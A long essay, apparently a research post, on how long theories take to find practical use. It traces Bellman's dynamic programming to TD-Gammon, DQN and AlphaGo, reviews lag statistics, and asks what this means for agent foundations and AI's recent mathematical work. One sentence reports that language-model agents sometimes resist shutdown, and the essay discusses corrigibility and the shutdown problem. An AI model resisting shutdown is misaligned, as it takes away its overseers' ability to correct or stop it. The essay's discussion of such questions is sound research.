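1,500,000 × 55 × 20 × 25,000 × 2 ≈ 8 × 10^13

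Adjusting the weights after each move brings the total to about 10^14, or a hundred trillion.

These inputs are rough. Untrained networks played games of several hundred or several thousand moves, which raises the total. But most of the numbers describing a backgammon position are zero, and a program that skipped them would do much less computation.

The 10^14 estimate can be checked against an earlier run, in which Tesauro trained a network of the same size on just over 300,000 games. That run took more than a month on an IBM RS/6000 workstation, and the formula gives about 2 × 10^13 operations for it. Dongarra (1993), in *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software*, lists two RS/6000 models at 9 and 15 million operations per second, which comes to 2 to 4 × 10^13 operations in a month. Tesauro doesn't say which model he had, but the two operation counts are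 close enough to suggest that 10^14 is right to within a factor of about three.

### The same training on older machines

The IBM 704 was a leading scientific computer when Bellman's book came out. BRL's *IBM 704* (1961), from a US Army survey of computers, gives 84 microseconds for an addition and 204 to 240 for a multiplication, or about 6,500 operations per second. The table's speeds for later machines come from Dongarra. The last column is for Tesauro's 1991 self-taught network, which saw only the raw board and became a good intermediate player. Tesauro trained it on 200,000 games in two weeks, which is about 10^13 operations at RS/6000 speeds.

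| Machine | Million operations per second | Time to train version 2.1 | Time to train the 1991 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 704 (mid-1950s) | 0.0065 | about 500 years | about 50 years |
| CDC 6600 (1964) | 0.48 | 6 to 7 years | 8 months |
| CDC 7600 (1969) | 3.3 | about a year | 5 weeks |
| Cray-1S (a later model of the 1976 Cray-1) | 12 to 110 | 10 days to 3 months | 1 to 10 days |
| IBM RS/6000 (1990) | 9 to 15 | 11 weeks to 4 months | 8 to 13 days |

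The range for the Cray is wide because its speed depended heavily on the programming. It performed 12 million operations per second with ordinary code in 1983 and 110 million with hand-tuned code on a larger problem. At its theoretical peak of 160 million, version 2.1 would have taken a week.

Nobody could have trained TD-Gammon in 1957. RAND, where Bellman worked, had an IBM 704 by the time of the Army's survey, with the largest memory available, 32,768 words. The weights alone would have filled three quarters of that memory. Skipping the zeros might have made the program five or ten times as fast, but training would still have taken at least 50 years.

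By 1969 the fastest computers could have done the job in about a year, and by 1976 in weeks or months. Slow computers therefore explain 12 to 19 of the 35 years between Bellman's book and TD-Gammon, and other causes explain the remaining 16 to 23.

### Who would have paid for it

That calculation assumes someone would have given a backgammon program months on one of the world's fastest computers. Tesauro did not expect the experiment to work. He called training on the whole game "an admittedly naive approach" and meant it only as a reference point for more sensible methods.

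Tesauro had good reasons for doubt. The convergence proof for temporal-difference learning required the learner to visit every possible state infinitely many times, which is hopeless with 10^20 positions. The trained network's estimates of its winning chances were also typically off by about 10%, while the best move and the next best often differ by 1% or less. The network still chose well because the moves available from one position lead to similar positions. Its estimates for these are off by about the same amount, so the errors mostly cancel when it compares them. He could see this only after training the network.

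Researchers can justify an experiment that will probably fail only if it takes little computing time. Even TD-Gammon's shorter, two-week run would have taken more than two years on a VAX 11/780, a minicomputer that many laboratories had in the 1980s. By 1990 it needed only two weeks on a single workstation. If hardware counts as available only when a researcher can risk wasting time on it, then the lack of hardware held TD-Gammon back almost until 1990 and accounts for nearly the whole gap.

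### The missing ideas

Tesauro names two developments that made the program possible: temporal-difference learning and new ways to learn complicated functions, including neural networks with several layers. Earlier learning programs mostly used either a table with an entry for every state or a linear function, which adds up a fixed score for each feature of a position.

A linear function can learn that leaving a piece exposed is bad, but not that holding a certain point is valuable early in the game and a liability later, because it always gives each feature the same weight. Backpropagation, the standard method for training networks that can learn such distinctions, became widely known in 1986, and Sutton published TD(λ) two years later.

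Even without layered networks, researchers could have gone further than they did. Tesauro found that his networks learned the linear part of the game first, and that this part alone played better than a typical human beginner. His smallest network trained in several hours on the RS/6000, which would have taken about a week on a CDC 6600. So from the mid-1960s, anyone with access to a good computer could have written a program that taught itself to play backgammon at a respectable beginner's level, if they had thought of the learning rule.

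Samuel's checkers program of 1959 came close to Tesauro's approach. It played against itself and adjusted its evaluation of a position using what it found by looking ahead. But its evaluation was a linear function of features that Samuel had worked out with human experts, and he found that it also needed a fixed intermediate goal of being ahead in pieces. Tesauro's program could work without expert-designed features or an intermediate goal.

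Repeating the result was easy once the ideas and cheap workstations were available. Boyan (1992), then a master's student at Cambridge, implemented the method and confirmed Tesauro's results as a summer thesis project. Since one student could do the work in a few months, a shortage of labour evidently did not cause the long wait.

### Two fields that seldom met

Some of the missing ideas only required someone to combine things that were already known. Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, say that researchers were slow to see the connection between dynamic programming and learning. They admit that nobody can be sure why, but they think the main cause was that the two subjects belonged to separate disciplines with different goals. *History of Reinforcement learning (IRL part-2)* (2020) reproduces their account.

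People usually pictured dynamic programming as a calculation that works backwards from the end. This probably added to the delay, because a learner has to move forwards through time.

Chris Watkins recalls in Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025* that, during his doctoral work at Cambridge, he realized reinforcement learning was a kind of dynamic programming that an agent carries out bit by bit as it explores. This led him to Q-learning. "By sheer good luck", he says, Barto was visiting his college, King's, in the spring of 1989, so Watkins could show him an early draft. Barto made helpful comments, and they passed a draft to Sutton.

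Q-learning didn't need fast computers. Its update rule fits on one line, and statisticians had been studying how to converge on a value from noisy samples since Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro's 1951 paper. Mathematically, someone could have written the rule down soon after Bellman's book, but it took 32 years. In a 1990 paper, Sutton cites Watkins's thesis and his own joint work with Barto and Watkins for the link between reinforcement learning and dynamic programming. He mentions only one earlier argument for AI systems that approximate dynamic programming, made by Paul Werbos in 1987.

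Few people worked on reinforcement learning in the first decades after Bellman. Gams, in *2024 ACM A.M. Turing Award*, calls it an "unfashionable curiosity" in the early 1980s, when Barto and Sutton began to formalize it. TD(λ) and Q-learning followed in less than ten years, so most of the 32 years passed before anyone was working steadily on the problem.

### Why the causes don't add up

These causes operated at the same time, so the 35 years can't be divided among them. If Bellman had had a Cray in 1957, a program like TD-Gammon would still have needed TD(λ). Assuming that idea came no sooner than 1988, the program could have appeared about four years earlier than it did. If he had instead had TD(λ) and backpropagation, a sponsor with a great deal of money could have produced the program between 1969 and 1976, and a researcher with an ordinary budget could have done so around 1990.

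Better ideas could therefore have saved up to 23 years. Better hardware could have saved only about four, unless it had also led people to the ideas sooner, which it might have. KubeDojo's *Reinforcement Learning Roots* describes how Sutton tested his method on a random walk through a short row of states, a problem that a computer of the 1950s could have handled. But people tend to look for methods that will do something interesting on the machines they have, and a program that taught itself to play backgammon at a beginner's level may not have seemed worth a week of computing on a CDC 6600.

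### DQN and AlphaGo

DQN required more computing, though not impossibly more. Mnih and colleagues reported that 50,000 updates of the network took about half an hour, and they followed training for about 100 such blocks, or two days per game. One run of the network takes about 6 million operations. Each update used 32 stored experiences, and each of these required the equivalent of about four runs, so the total is:

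5,000,000 × 32 × 4 × 6,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10^15

This is forty times the figure for TD-Gammon. The fastest machine in Dongarra's 1993 list, a four-processor NEC supercomputer, could in principle have done that much arithmetic in about three days, while an RS/6000 would have needed 8 to 14 years. DQN also kept its last million frames in memory. At one byte per pixel, they take up about 7 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary workstation could hold in 1993.

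The main ideas behind DQN were also available by 1993. Q-learning and the kind of image-recognition network DQN used both date from 1989, and Lin described experience replay in 1993. The next twenty years seem to have been mostly a wait for computing to become cheap and for people to regain confidence in large neural networks, which they did after the networks succeeded at image recognition in 2012. DQN also benefited from a new testbed, the Arcade Learning Environment, which let a program play dozens of Atari games through one interface.

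AlphaGo is the clearest case of waiting for hardware. Silver and colleagues used 50 graphics processors to train the first policy network for about three weeks, improve it through self-play for a day, and train the value network for a week. The size of the networks and the number of training steps imply roughly 10^20 operations, a million times TD-Gammon's total. The NEC machine would have needed about 200 years for the same training, and the world's fastest supercomputer could not have done it within a year until around 2000. Hardware therefore accounts for at least 43 of the 59 years from Bellman's book to AlphaGo.

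Researchers had tried TD-Gammon's method on Go long before that. *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, from 1993, reports that a plain network needed 659,000 games to narrowly beat Wally, a weak public program. Networks designed around the structure of Go learned far more efficiently but still played far below professional level.

Tesauro suggested that backgammon had been so much easier because of its dice. They make a self-taught program visit positions it would never have chosen, and they help ensure that even random games end. With dice, a small change in the position also usually changes the chance of winning only slightly, which is easier for a network to learn. TD-Gammon therefore owed part of its early success to the choice of game. Go also needed Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, so even unlimited computing in 2000 might not have produced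 AlphaGo right away.

### What agent foundations has to wait for

Most work in agent foundations consists of definitions and proofs, which need hardly any computing power. A shortage of it accounts for most of the wait between Bellman's work and AlphaGo, so this difference is the best reason to expect a shorter lag for agent foundations.

Some of the theory, however, describes ideal agents that no computer could run, such as AIXI, and a usable approximation might have to wait for better hardware, as Bellman's equation did. Waiting for hardware had an advantage for Bellman's theory, because computers kept improving whether or not anyone worked on the theory. A better definition of corrigibility requires work on the theory itself. Faster computers may even make matters worse by bringing transformative AI closer, unless people use them to run AI that does the theoretical work.

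The wait for concepts is more likely to recur than the wait for hardware. TD(λ) came 31 years after Bellman's book, so excluding the wait for hardware doesn't by itself make the lag short. But people had worked steadily on the problem for less than a decade of that time. The shorter figure may be the better guide for agent foundations, because people have been looking for the concepts there since at least 2014.

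That figure is too optimistic, however, because it starts with the people who succeeded and leaves out earlier efforts such as Samuel's. Barto and Sutton also had an easier task than agent foundations researchers in one respect, since Bellman had already written an equation for optimal decisions and they were looking for a way to learn them. Agent foundations still lacks an agreed equation for most of its problems, so its researchers have to find the equations as well as the methods for solving them.

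Researchers also need something to apply a theory to. Bellman had factories and warehouses from the start, and Tesauro had a game that a computer could play against itself millions of times. When Soares and Fallenstein wrote their agenda in 2014, no AI system looked much like the agents they had in mind. Today's language-model agents pursue goals over many steps and sometimes resist shutdown, so the wait is largely over for a theory that would help people test such systems. A theory of agents far more capable than people still has nothing to be tested on, and people will already be relying on it by the time such agents exist.

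Contact between fields is easier than it was in 1989. Watkins needed Barto to visit his college, whereas the theorem about world models reached a large AI developer within a year. But Sutton and Barto blamed the delay on different goals as well as separate disciplines, and faster publication doesn't change people's goals. A company may quickly adopt a theorem that helps it build more capable agents and still ignore one that shows its safety tests prove less than it hoped.

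The history of TD-Gammon also suggests that people use a theory once they can try it with few resources. Tesauro could risk two weeks on a method he doubted because failure would have wasted only computer time. Testing a definition of corrigibility on a small trained agent takes just as little, and theorists who choose problems they can test this way may see practical results much sooner than Bellman's followers did in backgammon. They can't do this with a theory whose first real test is a superhuman AI.

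## How long other theories took to find a use

Bellman's theory may have been unusually slow to pay off. Four other famous theories took 12 to 47 years. Statistical studies of research papers mostly find much shorter lags, some of only three or four years, largely because they count much weaker kinds of payoff.

### Four famous theories

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of rules. He proved that one universal machine can do the work of any other if that machine's rules are written on its tape. He wanted to settle a question in logic, but computers that store their programs in memory alongside their data work on the same principle. The first such computer to run a program was the Manchester Baby, on 21 June 1948. If that counts as the payoff, the lag was 12 years. Historians disagree about how much the Manchester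 engineers owed to Turing, since John von Neumann's 1945 report on computer design was a more direct model. The same kind of doubt applies to the link between Bellman and TD-Gammon.

Engineers took much longer to achieve what Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication showed was possible. He showed that every noisy channel, such as a crackling telephone line, has a maximum rate at which it can carry information. At any rate below the maximum, some way of encoding messages makes errors as rare as the sender likes. His proof averages over all possible codes. The average code is good enough, so at least one good code must exist, but the proof doesn't provide a usable one. With a code picked at random, the receiver would have to compare the signal with every possible message, of which there are 2^500 if a message holds 500 bits.

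In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes, in which two simple decoders pass estimates of each bit back and forth, improving them each time. These codes needed less than 20% more signal power than the theoretical minimum Shannon had published 45 years earlier. Engineers had used weaker codes long before, including one that sent pictures from Mars on the Mariner 9 spacecraft in 1971. Robert Gallager's 1960 doctoral thesis had described codes that can come about as close to the minimum as turbo codes do. Decoding Gallager's codes took more computing than was practical at the time, and researchers mostly neglected them until the 1990s.

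MIRI's chess example has a similar history. Deep Blue won its match against Garry Kasparov in 1997, 47 years after Shannon's 1950 paper on chess (46 by MIRI's count). But a program called Mac Hack had beaten a person in a tournament game in 1967. Much of the remaining wait was for hardware, since Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers agree on a secret key over a line that anyone can listen to, in 1976. Working methods followed almost at once, but few people needed to exchange secrets with strangers until they began shopping on the web. Netscape built the technique into its browser in about 1995, 19 years after the paper. Clifford Cocks had found an equivalent method in 1973 at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which kept it secret until 1997. Counted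 from his discovery, the lag was about 22 years.

| Theory | Earlier payoff | Lag in years | Best-known payoff | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's universal machine (1936) | none in practical computing | none | First stored-program computer (1948) | 12 |
| Shannon's coding limit (1948) | Error-correcting code on Mariner 9 (1971) | 23 | Turbo codes (1993) | 45 |
| Shannon on chess (1950) | Mac Hack wins a tournament game (1967) | 17 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov (1997) | 47 |
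| Public-key cryptography (1976) | PGP, a program for encrypting email (1991) | 15 | Secure web browsing (about 1995) | 19 |

Compared with these, Bellman's lag of 35 to 59 years is long but not extraordinary. Three of the four theories also had a more modest use years before the famous one, as Bellman's did. But a different choice of four theories could have given a different answer.

### From papers to patents

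The economists Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones avoided picking examples by using almost everything on record. *Tracing the links between basic research and real-world applications* (Jones and Ahmadpoor, 2017) describes their search for connections between 4.8 million US patents granted from 1976 to 2015 and 32 million journal articles published since the Second World War. If a patent cites a paper directly, that paper is at distance 1. If that paper cites another, the second paper is at distance 2, and so on. An algorithm found the shortest chain of citations for each patent and paper.

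Of the papers with at least one citation, 80% were linked to a patent through a chain of citations, and 61% of patents were linked back to a paper. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017) reports that patent applications came about 6 years after the papers they cited directly, while indirect links typically took up to 20 years. Jones concluded that discoveries pay off "in a couple of decades, not 50 or 100 years".

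Computer science papers were close to distance 1 on average. Mathematics papers were further away, and patents were less likely to cite them directly than papers in any other pure science. If results in agent foundations reach patents the way mathematics does, the 20-year figure is a better guide than the 6-year one.

Jones and Ahmadpoor open with the example of satellite navigation, which uses general relativity to correct the clocks on its satellites. Relativity uses a kind of geometry that Bernhard Riemann worked out in the nineteenth century. His lecture on it appeared in print in 1868, and the GPS network became fully operational in 1995, a lag of 127 years. Lags in Jones and Ahmadpoor's own data cannot exceed 70 years, because the data cover papers from 1945 onwards and patents up to 2015.

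The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the European Union, found an even shorter delay when it followed 172,683 papers from 6,671 of its projects (ERC 2023). Patent applications that cited these papers came 3.69 years after them on average, though another passage of the same report gives 3.07. The average covers only the 7.45% of papers that patents had cited.

The projects began between 2008 and 2016, and the patent records ended in 2021, so the records couldn't show a lag longer than about 13 years. They may also understate how useful the newer projects will turn out to be. Patents had drawn on 58% of the projects that started in 2008 but only 26% of those that started in 2016. The ERC attributes this difference to the time it takes to get results and apply for patents.

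Better communication spreads ideas faster, but people still have to turn them into working devices, and not every field has sped up. In *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations*, Perrons, Jaffe and Le (2020) found that the average delay between scientific findings and the clean-energy patents that use them has risen from about five years to about eight since the 1980s.

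### Seventeen years in medicine

Medical research is often said to take an average of 17 years to reach patients. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on delays in health research, three of which arrived at 17 years by measuring different things. One estimated the time from original research to use in practice. Another traced advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of papers, spanning 13 to 21 years depending on the treatment. The third gave 17 years as the upper limit for getting a drug from discovery to market.

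The estimate of the full lag to practice was a sum of averages for separate stages, taken from separate studies. One study reported a range of 6 to 13 years for its stage, so Morris and colleagues put the total at 17 to 23 years. They also suggest that different questions kept producing the same answer because the longest lags are hard to measure. Citation indexes, other records and people's memories go back only so far, which limits how high the averages can be.

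The lags also vary widely around these averages. One study in the review found that drugs went on sale between 11 and 67 years after the science that made them possible. Another traced highly cited medical treatments back to their first descriptions. For the middle half of these treatments, the delay before the first specific use ranged from zero to 221 years.

Some of the delay disappears when people want a result badly enough. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (2020) asked how a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years. Regulators authorized the first ones within a year of scientists publishing the virus's genome. But several of those vaccines relied on decades of earlier research into messenger RNA. The emergency shortened development and testing, but the basic ideas already existed. Researchers in agent foundations are still looking for basic ideas, so a similar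 emergency effort might shorten that field's lag much less.

### A stronger payoff takes longer

The statistical studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measure lags to different endpoints. In 1990, James Adams estimated that academic research in the US took about 20 years to affect productivity in manufacturing. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) also studied US science, but measured only how soon papers from one institution cite papers from another. The most common delay was about three years, both between universities and between universities and firms. The average delay is usually longer, because a few very late citations raise it without changing the most common delay.

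Farming has some of the longest lags that economists have estimated. In *R&D lags in economic models*, Wang, Alston and Pardey (2025) compared several models using long-run data for US agriculture and preferred one in which research affects productivity over 50 years. In such a model the effect builds up, peaks and then fades, so the first benefits arrive well before the 50 years are over. In an earlier review, *Slow Magic*, Alston, Pardey and colleagues (2023) argued that many economists get these delays wrong. Studies of industrial research often leave out the years it takes to create a technology and the years people take to adopt it.

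As a rule of thumb, the roboticist Rodney Brooks estimates that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a really solid laboratory demonstration, and some take far longer. Such a demonstration is a more practical payoff than a citation, but a less practical one than higher farm productivity.

| Study | What stops the clock | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | Another institution's paper cites the work | 3 years (most common) |
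| ERC | A patent application cites the paper | 3.7 years (average) |
| Perrons and colleagues | A clean-energy patent uses the finding | 5 years, later 8 (average) |
| Jones and Ahmadpoor | A patent cites the paper directly | 6 years (average) |
| Jones and Ahmadpoor | A patent draws on the paper through other work | typically up to 20 years |
| Morris and colleagues, on earlier estimates | Doctors use the result | 17 to 23 years |
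| Wang and colleagues | Farms stop gaining from the research | 50 years |

These studies cover different fields, so the choice of payoff doesn't explain all of the increase down the table. But a citation is a much smaller achievement than a treatment in general use, and it doesn't necessarily mean that the later work depended on the earlier. A citation study would record a very short lag for the theorem about world models, because the Qwen Team cited it within about a year. If the payoff is instead an AI system that is safer because of the theorem, the lag has not ended yet.

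Bellman's work found small uses early and famous ones late, which is fairly typical. The ERC's 3.7 years and Bellman's 56 measure the time to different milestones, the first a reference in a patent application and the second a machine that taught itself to play Atari games.

### Theories with no lag to count

Whichever payoff is measured, these averages include only research that reached it. A theory that hasn't been used has no lag to measure, so the averages leave out theories that will never be used as well as those whose use is still to come.

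*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) avoided this by starting with 101 papers from 1979 to 1983, in six major journals, whose authors clearly said that their work might lead to a new treatment or means of prevention. By October 2002, about twenty years later, 27 of the 101 had led to a published randomized trial, and 19 of those to at least one trial with a favourable result. Only five had led to a licensed clinical use. A patient could learn very little about the other 96 from the average lag for those five.

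Findings that had not reached a published human study within 10 to 12 years were unlikely to reach one later. The problems in MIRI's 2014 agenda are already getting old by that standard, although Gallager's codes were taken up again after about three decades of neglect. Progress to human studies was about eight times as fast when one of a paper's authors worked in industry. Companies may have sped up the work, or they may have joined the projects already closest to a product.

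A small example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose ten theories appear in the same year. Seven of them pay off, after 4, 8, 12, 16, 30, 40 and 58 years, and three never do. Someone who studies them after 20 years finds four payoffs and calculates:

average lag = (4 + 8 + 12 + 16) ÷ 4 = 10 years

Someone who waits 60 years finds all seven:

average lag = (4 + 8 + 12 + 16 + 30 + 40 + 58) ÷ 7 = 24 years

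The average more than doubled only because the second study ran longer. The average still leaves out the three failures, because they have no lag to include. But someone who picked one of the ten theories at random when they appeared would have had to wait 30 years for an even chance of a payoff, which is three times the lag the first study reports.

Some studies count only recent research, which limits the lag they can measure. Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, asked 76 American firms how much their new products and processes depended on academic research from the previous 15 years. The average lag was 7 years, and the cut-off meant it could not have exceeded 15.

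A better measure is the share of theories that find a use within a given time, but it needs care too when the theories differ in age. Suppose ten theories are 20 years old and ten are 10 years old. In each group, two found a use in their first ten years, and in the older group two more did in their second ten. So far 6 of the 20, or 30%, have found a use. That underestimates the share that find a use within 20 years, because half of the theories have had only ten.

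Statisticians deal with this by taking one period at a time. In their first ten years 4 of the 20 paid off, which leaves 80% still waiting. Eight of the older theories entered a second decade without a payoff, and two of those eight then succeeded, so 75% of them were still waiting at the end of it. Multiplying the two gives:

chance of a payoff within 20 years = 1 − 0.80 × 0.75 = 40%

This assumes that the younger theories will do as well in their second decade as the older ones did. The method uses what is known about every theory, including those that have not been put to use, and doesn't predict what will happen to any of them after year 20.

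Famous cases leave out failures, but they can also make the wait for a success look too long. In *Basic research to world-changing applications can take 6 months*, Roberts (2019) reports that a panel of Nobel and Kavli prizewinners said it takes anywhere from six months to 50 years to get from basic research to an application. Ben Feringa, a chemist on the panel, gave the example of the smartphone, which depends on transistors and display materials from the 1940s and 1950s. People retell stories like that partly because the gap is so long. A theory that found a modest use after two years is less memorable, even if such theories are common, and people rarely talk about theories that found no use.

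Bellman's lag, too, came into the discussion because his theory succeeded and its payoff was spectacular. A fair measure of agent foundations would start with every problem in the 2014 agenda, define the payoff in advance, and count how many of the problems have reached it. The shutdown problem would count as a success after twelve years if trained agents in a grid game are enough, but as unfinished if the payoff has to be an AI system that people rely on and can safely switch off.

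## What AI has done so far for theoretical research

People developed all the theories with a known lag without AI's help. By the end of 2026, AI had sharply changed the pace of mathematics, and there was some evidence of how well it did the other work that goes into a theory, such as running experiments and judging which ideas are worth pursuing. AI has done best at crisp tasks, whose results people can check, so its record in mathematics is a poor guide to how well it will do fuzzy tasks.

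### Open problems in mathematics

Many problems in mathematics have been open for decades, so recent progress can be compared with the past. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most they resolved in a single year was four. At that rate, 32 problems would take eight years.

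Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This doesn't support the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which needs more searching than theory.

The largest batch of results came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%.

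It had attempted many more. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure of approximately 4,000, so the success rates are:

problems with a published result = 372 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 9%

problems fully solved = 0.63 × 372 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 6%

A theorist who gave the model a problem of this kind could therefore expect a full solution about one time in seventeen. But specialists had already failed to solve these problems, so the model would presumably do much better on the ordinary steps of a theory paper, which the release doesn't measure.

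Many of the results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts it at about a third. Within four days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others, and Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research mathematics.

One of the results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis is that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on a single line. If true, it implies that the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be. The zeros not yet known to lie on the line could have been anywhere in a strip around it, except in a thin sliver at each edge. OpenAI's model ruled out the outer quarter of the strip. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge,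 a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the whole hypothesis with internal Claude models. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof is more than 250,000 pages long. Alpöge published it as millions of lines of Lean, without a written paper.

Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what people wanted to prove. For OpenAI's result on the zeros, this is easy and a mismatch is unlikely, because the statement is nine lines long and takes its definition of the function from Lean's main library of mathematics.

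Agent foundations has no such library for its central ideas, so a reader checking a definition of corrigibility has no accepted definition to compare it with.

### Checking proofs that people wrote

AI has also made it much quicker to check human proofs. In May 2026 Meta published what it said were Lean versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, but they were full of errors. In early September Anthropic used a swarm of AI agents to produce a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Experts accepted the proof, which ran to about 13 million lines and took 11 days to produce. Quanta Magazine reports that by 9 November Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours.

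Some proofs went many years without a formal check. Harald Helfgott announced in 2013 that he had proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and his corrected argument grew to more than 500 pages. A complete formal check came on 10 November 2026.

Checking can also reveal mistakes that nobody had noticed. The startup Axiom Math formalized the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which spans many papers and which no one person had fully understood. Axiom found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 of the published papers.

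Theorists in agent foundations could use the same tools, but would save less time than Helfgott did, because few people doubt their proofs.

### From a proof to a use

Three days after the October release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in an update to his blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results.

One of them gives a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and is used throughout engineering. Since the 1960s the best method has taken a number of steps proportional to n log n for a signal of n numbers. The new one takes n (log n)^0.999…, where the exponent has about thirteen nines. For a billion numbers, log n is about 30, and the new method saves far less than one step in a billion. Any extra overhead would cancel the gain. The theorem is remarkable because people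 had failed to beat n log n for some sixty years, but Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to deploy the algorithm soon.

He is confident that if mathematicians come to understand the ideas in all 372 cases, they will eventually find new uses for them, some of them practical. When he wrote, people had understood almost none of the proofs.

His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for many years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the problems the model solved. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, it is hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than known methods do. She found the model's paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. When she asked a model what one component of the proof achieved, it had to combine claims from all over the paper.

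The October results show how quickly AI can produce a theorem, but they are too recent to show much about how soon one becomes useful. In Bellman's case, faster proofs would not have supplied the computers that TD-Gammon needed.

Some critics expect theorems produced by AI never to be put to use. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people have read it, criticized it and absorbed it into their own thinking. They think a flood of unread proofs will use up limited human attention and result in a "sterile repository of dead logical artifacts".

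DeMillo and Lipton are right that attention is scarce, as Moshkovitz's experience shows. But people often use mathematics without understanding the proof behind it. An engineer can run a faster algorithm after reading only what it does, and TD-Gammon worked although no theorem covered it. Understanding the proof matters more to people adapting an idea to a new problem. Aaronson also mentions the possibility of letting AI do the understanding and applying as well, which DeMillo and Lipton would dislike.

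A few of the new results have already led to further mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reported on 1 August that the disproof had inspired other work. Leech and colleagues found a follow-up to the October result on Riemann's function within days. Citation studies count payoffs of this kind, which were also the quickest to arrive for human research.

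AI may also shorten delays like the one between Bellman's book and Q-learning, which came 32 years later partly because the people who knew dynamic programming and the people who studied learning rarely met. A model trained on both literatures could connect them even if the two groups never met. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses to the October release, Roman Sauer describes finding his favourite technique in the model's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. The technique replaces a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time.

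In Sauer's case, however, somebody had already written down both problems, so what the model had to prove was already clear. Watkins had no such list, so he first had to notice that there was a connection worth looking for.

### Experiments with a score to improve

In an August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten language model failures, and gave them a score for every attempt. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour, looked at the score and tried again.

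Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

improvement = (score after training − score before) ÷ (highest possible score − score before)

If a method raises a model's score from 0.5 to 0.8 on a test whose maximum is 1, it achieves 60% of the possible improvement (0.3 ÷ 0.5). The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these percentages, which is zero if any test score fails to improve, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing very well on one test and ignoring the others.

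For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods still helped when the researchers applied them to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, in 6.4 hours on average. For three of the failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities.

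The comparison favored the agents. The researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, which makes them look better than they are. If 150 equally good methods had scores that differed only by normally distributed chance, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and conclude only that AI can supply promising methods on a scale that people can't match. An agent also costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

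Another part of the study bears on Nesov's argument that unfinished human work will help AI researchers. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from an experienced researcher's idea, which the agents had to implement first and could then improve or abandon. On these problems, those runs did not do measurably better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

That is weak evidence against Nesov's view, because the agents could use a score to check which ideas worked. He expects human preparation to matter where an AI would otherwise have to trust its own judgement. Both sets of agents had also read the published research, so even those without a human idea built on earlier human work.

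frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, proposes that people hand over as many tasks of this kind as they can. If a number shows how well an AI has done, people can use its work without trusting it. Some questions resist being turned into a number, though, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

### Choosing the next experiment

A researcher with a fixed goal still has to decide what to try next and how to interpret the result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming. In each of eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data, the AI under test described an experiment in words. A second AI, the same one in every run, wrote the code and reported the results. Each run could use one graphics processor for 40 hours.

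The researchers also recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, who worked through the same coding AI. They took the best human attempt on each task as the standard and compared how much computing each side needed to reach the same score:

multiplier = computing the expert needed ÷ computing the AI needed

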